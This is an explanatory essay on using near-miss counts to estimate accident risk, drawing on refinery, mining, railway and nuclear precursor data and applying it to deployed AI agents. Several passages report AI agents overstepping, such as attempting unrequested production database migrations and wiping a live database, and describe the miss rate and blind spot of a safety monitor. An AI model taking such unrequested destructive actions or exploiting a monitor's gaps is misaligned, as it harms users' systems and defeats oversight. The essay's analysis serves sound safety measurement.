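# Near-miss rates as a measure of risk: what process safety can and cannot offer for deployed AI

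## What a near-miss rate measures, and what is needed to turn it into a risk

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or luck stopped it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have few accidents to learn from, as Tamuz observed in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004), so they also collect near misses. A near-miss rate is the number of these events divided by the amount of activity that produced them. Safety engineers mostly use near misses to find things to repair. To estimate from the rate how likely an accident is, they need information that the count does not contain. Companies that build and run AI systems now keep similar counts and have the same problem.

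On February 18, 2015, hydrocarbons flowed backwards through an idled unit of the ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, and exploded in a pollution-control device. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), a large fragment hit scaffolding within a few feet of tanks of hydrofluoric acid, which can kill at 30 parts per million. When the CSB released the report, it added that the debris had narrowly missed a tank holding tens of thousands of pounds of the acid mixture, and that about 148,000 people lived in the surrounding city. The explosion itself caused damage, so the event was a near miss only for the acid. ExxonMobil had assessed the risk only to units within 50 feet of the device, and the acid unit was about 80 feet away.

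Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of cases in which its AI agents took initiative that the user had not intended. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions one entry, an attempt to run migrations (commands that alter a database's structure) on a production database, the live one that a business depends on. Anthropic calls it an attempt and does not say what stopped it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, lists a case from August 2026 in which a migration command meant for a disposable test database reportedly wiped a developer's live one.

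### Terms

A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident, whether or not anyone felt endangered. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, gas had leaked past the O-ring seals on earlier launches, and in colder weather the same leak would have destroyed those shuttles too. Corcoran, in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), calls many of the earlier launches "secret" near misses because the people in charge did not recognize them as near misses. By contrast, everyone could see that it was a near miss when a steam pipe broke in the mid-1990s at Millstone Unit 2, an American nuclear plant, while the workers who might have stood beside it were at lunch.

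Definitions of a near miss vary. Corcoran treats it as a precursor that almost became an accident. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, do the same, describing an accident as a sequence of events and a near miss as a sequence cut off close to its end. They admit that deciding how close a sequence must come to count is partly subjective. In a survey of chemical companies that they cite, 68% of respondents were confused about what to report. Two plants with identical dangers can therefore report quite different numbers of near misses.

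A barrier is a safeguard that can stop an event from becoming harm, such as a relief valve or a colleague who reads a command before it runs. Some barriers are weak. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve commands by default. Users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic warns that people stop paying close attention to them. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, measured in hours, reactor-years, miles, conversations or agent runs. A leading indicator is a measure meant to change before the accident rate does. A near-miss rate is one candidate, and the share of safety valves overdue for inspection might be another.

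### Two identities

The link between near misses and harm is a multiplication:

**harm rate = near-miss rate × conversion factor**

The conversion factor is the probability that a given kind of event ends in harm once it reaches the dangerous state. The rate must therefore count every such event, including those that ended in harm and so were not strictly near misses. When harm is rare, including them barely changes the rate.

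Nobody observes the near-miss rate directly, however. What an organisation has is a number in a log:

**recorded count = exposure × near-miss rate × detection probability**

The detection probability is the share of near misses that the counting system notices and records.

Suppose a company's coding agents run a million sessions in a month, and in one session out of 1,000 an agent tries a destructive command that nobody asked for. The company's monitor records half of these 1,000 attempts, or 500. One attempt in 200, or five in total, gets past every barrier and destroys something. The next month, the monitor records 1,000 attempts. Any of the last three rows below would explain the increase.

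| | Sessions | Attempts per 1,000 sessions | Share detected | Recorded count | Harms | Harms per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1 million | 1 | 50% | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| More danger | 1 million | 2 | 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

When use doubles, total harm doubles, which matters to a regulator, but each session is as safe for the user as before. The row for better detection assumes that the monitor only detects events. If it also blocks what it detects, as Claude Code's monitor does in "auto mode", better detection lowers the conversion factor too, and the recorded count rises while harm falls.

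Older industries have trouble detecting near misses. American pilots who report a possible violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gain limited immunity from punishment. Some reports are long and reflective, while others seem to be filed only to avoid a penalty. Tamuz concludes that, because reporting is voluntary, changes in the number of reports are not reliable signs of changes in safety. Gnoni and Saleh advise managers never to make a lower number of reports a goal. In the studies they review, workers in oil and gas, chemicals and construction filed between 0.5 and 4 reports per full-time employee per year, but nobody can tell from such figures which sites were dangerous and which had workers who reported candidly. Drug researchers call the same effect detection bias. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024), by Hammad, Davis and Afsar,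 explains that doctors who test one group of patients more closely find more side effects in it.

An automated monitor has an advantage over a pilot here, since its owner can test it. Anthropic ran the classifier behind auto mode, a model that decides whether to block each risky action, on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also left out oversteps that nobody noticed, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The unnoticed oversteps may well be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

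The second identity also leaves out false alarms. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 were truly dangerous, false alarms would outnumber correct blocks by nearly five to one, so a raw count of blocked actions would mostly measure how much work the agent did.

### Where the conversion factor comes from

Analysts get the conversion factor in three main ways. They can assume a fixed ratio between minor and serious events, as in the accident pyramid used in industrial safety. Corcoran puts this ratio at about ten between successive levels of severity, based on admittedly anecdotal experience. They can also model the barriers that were still in place and calculate the probability that all of them would have failed, as nuclear regulators do. Or they can measure how close each event came to causing harm, such as the seconds left before two cars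 would have collided, and extrapolate from those measurements to the value at which harm occurs.

Dividing recorded harms by recorded events usually gives a wrong estimate of how often events end in harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those, or 24%, involved actual harm. This does not mean that one agent mishap in four does damage, because a wiped database is far more likely to become public than a command that somebody cancelled. The catalogue would show the same 24% if only one mishap in 100 ended in harm, provided that all the harmful ones and about 3% of the harmless ones became public.

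Extrapolation requires a critical threshold, meaning a value of a measurable quantity at which failure occurs. At Torrance, this was the pressure below which steam could no longer hold back the hydrocarbons, a value set by physics. An action level, by contrast, is a count or rate at which an organisation has decided in advance to stop or change something. ExxonMobil could have set action levels, but the CSB found that it had set no safe operating limits for the idled unit and no conditions that required staff to shut it down.

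Claude Code's auto mode sets an action level at three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, at which point the software stops the agent and calls in a human. Anthropic could have set the session limit at 15, since nothing outside the software changes at the twentieth blocked action. An engineer who knows the critical threshold can set the action level safely below it. Developers of AI agents usually know of no such threshold, so they choose the number by judgement, and staying below it does not show how far an agent is from causing harm.

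### What holds when the conversion factor is unknown

Even when the conversion factor is unknown, it is a probability and cannot exceed 1. So if every harm must pass through the counted state, the true near-miss rate is an upper bound on the harm rate. In the invented example, at most one session in 1,000 can end in harm. This bound is crude (the actual harm rate was 200 times lower), but it requires no theory of how accidents develop. It does require the true near-miss rate. The company's log records only one attempt per 2,000 sessions, and using that rate would set the bound at half its correct value.

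The condition about the counted state is easy to get wrong. ExxonMobil had installed carbon monoxide analysers to warn of flammable gas because it believed that any hydrocarbons reaching them would have partly burned on the way, producing carbon monoxide. That is true when the unit is hot and running, but the idled unit was not hot enough to start the burning, so the hydrocarbons arrived without carbon monoxide. A count of carbon monoxide alarms would have set no upper limit on explosions of this kind. Claude Code has a comparable gap by design. In auto mode, edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier, so harm caused by such an edit never passes the point where the software counts blocked actions.

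If the conversion factor and the detection probability stay constant, a developer can also measure trends in risk without knowing either number. The two cancel when one month's rate is divided by another's, so a 30% fall in recorded near misses per session means a 30% fall in risk. But a developer that replaces its model or retunes its monitor has probably changed both numbers.

A shift in the mix of events can also lower the total while raising the expected harm, even if nobody changes the system. Suppose that a month has 1,000 attempts, of which 900 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in harm and 100 each have a 1 in 20 chance. The expected number of harms is 5.9. If the next month has 400 attempts of the first kind and 200 of the second, the total falls by 40% but expected harms rise to 10.4. Counting each kind separately avoids this problem, provided that someone has sorted the events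 sensibly beforehand.

### When nothing has happened

Often no events occur in the *n* trials observed. The usual tool is then the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the event's probability at about 3/*n*. If the probability is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* once *n* exceeds about 30.

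Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, use the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The risk could still be as high as 3%. They stress that this is a worst case and a poor guide to the most likely value. Their formula for a best estimate, 2/(5*n*) for *n* patients, gives 0.4%.

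The rule depends on several assumptions, and tests of AI agents often fit most of them poorly. One assumption is that trials are independent. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), agents never broke a particular rule in 456 runs, which suggests an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But the runs covered only 114 different tasks, and if the tasks are the independent units, the bound is 2.6%. Zero violations also shows only that agents followed the rule as written. In the same paper, agents never broke the rule "check usage before refuelling", although in one run the agent checked the reading and then refuelled despite what it showed.

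The observer must also notice every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero adverse effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. If a monitor catches only half of the events, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The value of *n* must be known too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that their denominators counted different things. An OpenAI result counted repeated attempts at one task, while one from Anthropic counted whole tasks with up to 30 tries each. A 0% reported without a denominator may even be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

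Finally, the tester has to choose *n* in advance. Suppose an agent fails in 3% of runs, and the tester makes a useless repair after every failure and restarts the count. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 100 clean runs, so the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is around 60%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, the probability that the next run brings a new kind of failure. Its bound on that probability stays valid however often the developer checks it, and testing ends when the bound drops below a tolerance that the developer chose at the start.

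Even when all the assumptions hold, the rule requires three million clean runs to show that harm occurs in fewer than one run in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, no feasible test is large enough for a result of zero harms to be informative, and that the field should ask for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the point about very small failure probabilities to software reliability research from 1993.

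The best argument for counting near misses is that they are common enough to measure. Suppose 10,000 runs produce ten dangerous attempts and no harm. The rule of three bounds the harm rate at 300 per million runs. Suppose the developer then stages 300 dangerous attempts of the same kind, and the barriers stop every one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends tests of this sort, in which engineers plant controlled failures in realistic workflows. The rule of three now bounds the conversion factor, the share of dangerous attempts that end in harm, at 1%. Ten attempts in 10,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 17 in 10,000, and multiplying the two bounds gives at most 17 harms per million runs, with at least 90% confidence. Showing the same from harm-free runs alone would take about 135,000 runs. The combined bound holds only if the monitor saw every real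 attempt, harm cannot occur without an attempt of the kind being counted, and the real attempts are no harder to stop than the staged ones.

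## Refineries and mines: do minor events predict disasters?

The accident pyramid is the oldest source of conversion factors. Herbert Heinrich, who worked in American insurance, introduced it in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of 330 similar accidents to the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Frank Bird, working for the Insurance Company of North America, later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, Bird's pyramid has 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible damage.

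One event in 330 ends in a serious injury in Heinrich's figures, and one in 641 in Bird's. A pyramid based on West German records has an estimated 70,000 near accidents for every death. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) explains that such differences are to be expected because each kind of work should have its own ratio. Railway maintenance workers, for example, are more likely than others to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with little in between. If so, an average over many kinds of work is a poor conversion factor for any one of them.

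Safety managers drew two conclusions from the pyramid. The first was that minor accidents can be used to forecast deaths, which assumes that the ratio between the two stays stable. The second was that fixing the causes of minor accidents will prevent deaths, which assumes that the two share causes. Wright calls this second assumption the common-cause hypothesis. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, when a driver tries to beat a train over a level crossing, the train's speed and weight help determine whether anyone dies. If trains became faster, more of these collisions would be fatal, even though drivers would be making the same mistake.

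Heinrich's evidence for common causes was weak. He gave each of about 50,000 accidents a single cause, apparently without anyone else checking his choices, and his original data are no longer available. The 1980 edition of his book, co-written with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, rejected the idea. It cited American figures for a 40-year period in which accident frequency fell by 80%, but the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by only 67%. If the ratio were fixed, both would have fallen by 80%. The accidents that remained were about 65% more likely to have one of these outcomes. Wright points out that the two rates still fell together, so there may be a connection even if the ratio is not fixed.

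### Texas City and the new pyramid

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while starting up a unit. Relief devices opened and sent hot, flammable liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid overflowed and ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), BP and the rest of the industry had typically judged safety by ordinary workplace injuries, such as slips, trips and falls. BP had also collected some information it could have used to measure process safety (the control of hazardous materials), but it did not use it systematically.

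The Baker panel, an independent panel that reviewed BP's American refineries, concluded that low personal-injury rates do not show that a plant has its process hazards under control. Older evidence from chemical plants supports this. Wright cites a 1993 comparison that found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and releases of hazardous material, either within or between companies. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all lost-time injuries at one Dutch chemical plant happened during activities like walking around the site and using the stairs. Better handrails would reduce such injuries but would not reduce the risk of overfilling a tower.

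The panel also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, which record failures after the fact. Hopkins (2009) argues in *Thinking about process safety* that the panel sometimes confused this problem with the first. A company can have leading and lagging indicators of either kind of safety. If BP had tracked a leading indicator of falls, such as the share of stairways with worn treads, it would still have learned nothing about its tower.

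In 2007 the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard for measuring process safety. API published it in 2010 as *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition. The standard rebuilds the pyramid from events in which a plant loses control of hazardous material or comes closer to doing so. A fall from a ladder does not count unless a chemical release caused it. The figures below come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide that the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, aligned with the standard's second edition.

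| Tier | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with major consequences: a death, an injury that costs workdays, fire damage of $100,000 or more, an official evacuation, or a large quantity released | Ten barrels of gasoline (1,400 kg) leak onto concrete within an hour |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences: a less serious injury, fire damage of $2,500 to $100,000, or a smaller quantity | 500 kg of gasoline leaks within an hour |
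| 3 | A challenge to a safety system that stops short of Tier 2 | A high liquid level triggers an automatic compressor shutdown |
| 4 | The performance of staff and management systems | The share of safety training completed on schedule |

A leak's tier depends on its speed as well as its quantity. If the ten barrels leak steadily over two weeks, the event belongs to neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, although the company may record it in Tier 3. Tier 3 can also include faults that staff find before anything goes wrong. In one of CCPS's examples, workers replacing a rupture disk, which is meant to burst when the pressure gets too high, found that its shipping cover was still on.

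Companies report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events as rates. They multiply the number of events by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 people work in a year, and divide by the total hours worked. A refinery with 1,000 workers and two Tier 1 events in a year has a rate of 0.2. Dividing by hours allows comparison between large and small companies, but hours worked are a loose measure of exposure to explosions. If the refinery automated half of its jobs and kept the same pipes and tanks, the same two events would give a rate of 0.4. A plain rate also gives a small fire the same weight as a disaster, so companies calculate a second rate in which each Tier 1 event scores between 1 and 135 points for severity.

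Tiers 3 and 4 are for a company's own use. In testimony to the CSB, API (2012) explained that the industry's processes range from simple blending to reactions that release large amounts of heat, some at extreme pressures. Each site therefore has its own barriers and needs its own indicators. A plant with many automatic shutdown systems will record more shutdowns than a plant with few, but those systems may also make it safer.

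Even within one plant, a change in the number of near misses is hard to interpret. CCPS tells companies to treat a rise as a warning that something worse may follow. But it also says that a rise is a good sign when a reporting programme is new, because staff have become more alert, and that serious events may well decrease at the same time. CCPS also recommends checking that the tiers form a pyramid, with few Tier 1 events relative to Tiers 3 and 4. Almost any plant that records its near misses would pass this check, whether or not those near misses predict anything.

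The UK's Health and Safety Executive recommends starting from the barriers instead. The 2016 AIChE magazine article *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* describes a storage tank with a level controller and a switch that cuts off the inflow when the level gets dangerously high. The plant tracks what share of these devices pass inspection and how often their failure causes or nearly causes an overfill. These figures are hard to compare between sites, but each one relates to a known way that a specific accident can happen. At Texas City, such figures for the tower would have been more relevant than any injury rate.

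### Evidence that Tier 3 events predict Tier 1 events

Public evidence that Tier 3 events predict Tier 1 events is thin. API's annual industry survey collects data only on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events (API, 2022), so it cannot provide this evidence. Pooling Tier 3 data would also be difficult because each site chooses its own Tier 3 indicators.

Companies therefore have to test their own indicators. CCPS's training workshop *Process Safety Metrics* (2014) teaches participants to test each Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicator for its "leading value." *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance* (Kessler and Forest, 2012) proposes methods for checking whether an indicator correlates with actual incidents. One is the chi-square test, which compares the observed pattern with the pattern expected if the indicator and incidents were unrelated.

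Such tests need a lot of data. Suppose a company has records for 100 plant-years. In 50 of them, relief valves opened often, and a Tier 1 event followed within a year in 10 cases. In the other 50, the valves seldom opened, and a Tier 1 event followed within a year in five cases. The risk was twice as high after years when the valves opened often, but a chi-square test shows that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Companies want a leading indicator because serious events are rare, but that rarity also makes the indicator hard to validate.

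The evidence is somewhat better for measures like those in Tier 4. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 28 offshore oil and gas installations that surveyed 2,188 workers about safety climate, meaning how much priority they thought safety had at their workplace. Their answers predicted incidents over the next 12 months. Incidents in the previous 12 months also predicted the answers, so the survey may partly have measured workers' memories of recent incidents.

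### Deaths in American mines

Mining offers a much larger test, because American mines must report certain dangerous events even when nobody gets hurt. These include unplanned roof falls, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used reports from 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether near misses and injuries at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. The data contained 668 fatal years, meaning years in which a particular mine had at least one death. Yorio and colleagues later ran a similar analysis on 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 fatal years.

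Each result is an odds ratio, the factor by which one additional event multiplies the odds of a death at that mine in the following year. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Event in the previous year | 2000–2012, no controls | 2000–2012, controlling for hours worked and the other event types | 2006–2017, controlling for hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Injury without lost or restricted days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
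| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | not significant |

Much of the effect in the first column comes from mine size, since a mine with more workers has more events of every kind. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other event types, the odds ratio for a disabling injury fell from 6.63 to 1.37, and the effect of lesser injuries disappeared. Near misses were the only type of event that predicted deaths in all three analyses. The later study is only a partial replication because the two study periods share seven years. The studies may disagree about injuries partly because the later one examined each type of event separately, while the controlled model in the earlier one included all four types at once.

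The effect of near misses is small. In the earlier study, roughly one mine in 300 had a death in a given year. If each extra near miss multiplies the risk by 1.02, ten would raise an average mine's risk from about 0.33% to about 0.4%. That difference could help a regulator decide which mines to inspect first, but nearly all the mines with bad records would still have no deaths the next year.

Yorio and Moore calculate that it takes about 83 near misses to match the effect of one disabling injury. They seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply, so 25 near misses at 1.08 each are enough to reach 6.63. With the controlled figures, the number falls to 16. The correction strengthens their broader conclusion that the data do not support a fixed ratio, because the answer depends so heavily on the model.

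Whether a pyramid appeared depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted the injuries. With the official categories and no controls, injuries that cost no workdays predicted deaths better than injuries that did, the reverse of the expected order. The expected order appeared when they grouped mines by total lost or restricted days in a year. After controlling for hours, the odds of a death were 1.75 times as high in mines with 17 to 100 such days as in mines with none, and 2.69 times as high in mines with more than 100. But they chose these groups after trying others on the same data, so the groups should be tested on new data before anyone relies on them.

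The near misses and the deaths mostly involved different hazards. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that roof falls account for 73% of near misses but only 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, accounts for 29% of deaths but 0.4% of near misses. Mines do not have to report when a truck almost runs over a miner. Most deaths therefore did not involve anything like the events being counted, and the near-miss rate is not an upper bound on the death rate.

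It is unclear why near misses predict deaths under these conditions. Yorio and Moore suggest that many of the roof falls could easily have killed someone, but this cannot explain much if roof falls caused so few of the deaths. Roof falls might also indicate that a mine is underground, and underground mines are dangerous in other ways too. Sand and gravel mines, which generally operate in the open, made up 46% of the sample, and neither study controlled for the type of mine. Roof falls might also be a sign of poor management. In either case, counting roof falls would help to find dangerous mines, but preventing the falls would not necessarily prevent deaths from haulage. Yorio and colleagues warn that their results show prediction, not causation.

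Mines also reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death, while the number of injuries did not change significantly. Yorio and colleagues think that a death makes managers and workers more aware of near misses and more willing to report them. If so, a death raises the detection probability, and a mine that becomes safer afterward can appear more dangerous.

Yorio and colleagues cite studies from construction and commercial aviation in which fewer reported injuries or incidents predicted more fatalities. One explanation is that pressure to report low numbers leads people to hide risks, a problem that also affects voluntary reporting in hospitals.

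### Do near misses and serious accidents share causes?

Wright tested the common-cause hypothesis on 240 incidents at a British train company. Seventeen involved a death or injury, 25 involved damage, and 198 were near misses, many of which involved a train passing a red signal. Using a list of 21 possible causes, such as fatigue, poor training and broken rules, Wright assigned 750 causes to the incidents. Two people who independently coded 14 of the incidents agreed on 78% of the codes. Wright then compared each cause's share of the total at the three levels of severity.

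Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly, and all three were more common in the serious incidents. Problems with procedures made up 17% of the causes of deaths and injuries, compared with 7% of the causes of near misses. Training problems made up 8% and under 1%, and errors from a lack of knowledge made up 10% and 2%. Wright considers this qualified support for the hypothesis. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) later studied Dutch trains that had passed red signals and also found that accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes.

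The British result is weaker than it looks. With only 17 deaths and injuries, even a large difference can fail a strict significance test. Technical factors made up 5% of the causes in that group and 14% among near misses, but the difference was not significant. The quality of the investigations also varied. Formal panels investigated the serious incidents, while more than half of the near misses came from drivers' confidential reports. Wright acknowledges that managers may have been more inclined than drivers to blame training and procedures. The categories are also broad. Overlooking a signal and forgetting to stop at a station could both be coded as "attention", although the first is far more likely to kill someone.

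Critics of the hypothesis argue that minor and severe injuries often result from different kinds of accident. According to the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities, but a negligible share of temporary disabilities. In the mining data, handling materials caused 35% of the injuries that led to no lost workdays, but it was not among the ten leading causes of death. A mine that taught its workers to lift properly might greatly reduce its injury count without changing its death rate.

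Hale replies that companies should count only events that could have caused serious harm, and that each type of accident needs its own pyramid. This is closer to what Heinrich originally did, which was to start from a serious injury and ask how often a similar sequence of events had ended less badly. Yorio and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,000 serious incidents that supports Hale's view, in which minor events could reveal the causes of major ones only when both involved the same hazard. API's standard follows this reasoning by leaving out ordinary falls. But a company that adds up all its Tier 3 events is still combining different hazards, such as blocked vents and runaway reactions.

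Hale's approach requires someone to decide which events could have been serious. In the confidential reporting system that Wright helped develop for British railways, the people who filed the reports made this judgement, and they rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal. Some may have exaggerated to be taken seriously, and others may have imagined every possible failure happening at once. The system's administrators also tried a rating scale of their own, but it proved unreliable.

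An event's potential for harm may have little to do with its cause. When a train passes a red signal, the track layout determines whether it could meet another train, and the driver may have made the same mistake in a harmless place as in a deadly one. Similarly, an AI agent that runs a destructive command may hit a disposable test database or a live one. A developer that discards the harmless cases loses most of its evidence about how often the agent makes this mistake. If it keeps them, it also needs to know how often the agent has access to a live database in order to estimate how often the mistake will cause serious harm.

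## Nuclear reactors: weighing each precursor by the barriers that were left

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, calculates a separate conversion factor for each near miss instead of applying a fixed ratio to all of them. Its analysts base the factor on which barriers failed and how reliable the remaining ones usually are. They call it the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. A core keeps giving off heat after it shuts down, so most paths to damage involve losing the water or the pumps that carry the heat away.

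The method comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which calculated the accident risk of commercial reactors. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 recommended analysing real events in the same way. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) argues that the timing narrowed the programme, because people wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same accident.

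### How the NRC scores an event

The programme has unusually good records. Federal rules require plants to report failures of safety functions, and NRC inspectors work permanently at each site, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute." The detection probability is close to 1 for these events but lower for small faults. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) states that plants do not usually report the failure of one of several parallel safety systems.

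Scoring an event takes four steps. First, a contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, reads the reports and selects those that meet certain criteria, such as a loss of grid power or the failure of an emergency pump. This removes about 85% of the reports.

An analyst then places the event on an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event, which upsets normal operation, and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails. Every path ends in either a safe state or core damage. The trees of the early 1980s covered only four initiating events: loss of the main water supply that removes heat, loss of grid power, a small leak of coolant and a break in a steam line. Analysts used one set of trees for each of the two American reactor designs. The NRC now has a computer model for each plant.

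Next, the analyst assigns a failure probability of 1 to whatever failed. The other barriers keep their usual failure probabilities, even if they worked during the event, since they might not work next time. Finally, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage, allowing for repairs that the plant's staff could have made in time.

If a barrier was broken but was not needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The NRC has used the higher cut-off to judge its own performance, aiming for no more than one significant precursor a year.

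Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 per year. A diesel generator should then start, but it fails 1% of the time. If it fails, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until power returns, but the pump fails 5% of the time. The core is damaged only if both barriers fail.

| What happened | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The grid failed and the diesel started | 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |
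| The grid failed, the diesel failed and the pump worked | 1 × 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Staff found that the diesel had been broken for a tenth of a year, during which the grid never failed | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, minus the normal risk for that period | about 0.0001 |

The second case is 100 times as serious as the first, but a plain count would treat all three alike, and nobody was hurt in any of them. The third shows why duration matters. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee mistakenly closed a valve, disabling one cooling system while a parallel one was down for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve after four minutes, less than one hundred-thousandth of a year, so the event did not count as a precursor.

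Analysts can use physics to answer many of the yes-or-no questions on these trees. In November 2023, staff at Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. Engineers calculated that the system would still have worked, so the NRC dropped the case. At Farley Unit 1 in Alabama in 1978, two emergency pumps started, but open bypass valves diverted their flow, so analysts counted the pumps as failed.

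### Recent results

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and identified nine precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). A tenth came from an inspection. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest of any ten-year period in the programme's history. With about 95 reactors (Nuclear Engineering International, *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*), that is roughly one precursor for every 13 reactor-years.

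Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of risk. Hunter finds no significant trend in either the number or the total risk and infers that the industry's risk management remains effective. But when two events make up most of the total, a trend test would probably miss even a large change in risk.

Whether an event counts as a precursor depends on the plant as well as the score. For initiating events, the NRC raises the cut-off at plants where a complete loss of the normal cooling systems would score above one in a million. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024 scored 6 in a million, below that plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so it did not count. A loss of grid power at South Texas Unit 1 that July counted despite its lower score of 4 in a million.

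### Adding the scores together

To estimate how often accidents happen, an analyst can add up the scores of all events and divide by the number of reactor-years. In the invented example, the true rate of core damage is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 100,000 reactor-years. In 1,000 reactor-years, the scores should therefore add up to 0.01 on average. But if the analyst scores everything that comes to light, they add up to nearly five times as much. (The table assumes that the diesel is broken 1% of the time and the pump 5% of the time, which is why they fail when needed.)

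| What the analyst scores | Expected amount in 1,000 reactor-years | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure, diesel works | 19.8 events | 0.0005 each | 0.0099 |
| Grid failure, diesel fails, pump works | 0.19 events | 0.05 each | 0.0095 |
| Grid failure, both fail: core damage | 0.01 events | 1 each | 0.01 |
| Broken diesel, no grid failure | 10 years | 0.001 per year | about 0.01 |
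| Broken pump, no grid failure | 50 years | 0.0002 per year | about 0.01 |

Each row alone gives roughly the right answer, but adding the rows counts a single path to an accident five times, once for each way of observing part of it. The first large study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), scored both initiating events and broken safety systems, so it was open to this bias.

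The risk analyst Vicki Bier worked on the problem in *Statistical methods for the use of accident precursor data in estimating the frequency of rare events* (1993). The basic remedy is to use each observation once. An analyst can estimate the rate of grid failures from the grid failures, and the failure rates of the diesel and the pump from their starts and tests, then multiply the three. The individual scores remain useful for ranking events, but the analyst no longer adds them up.

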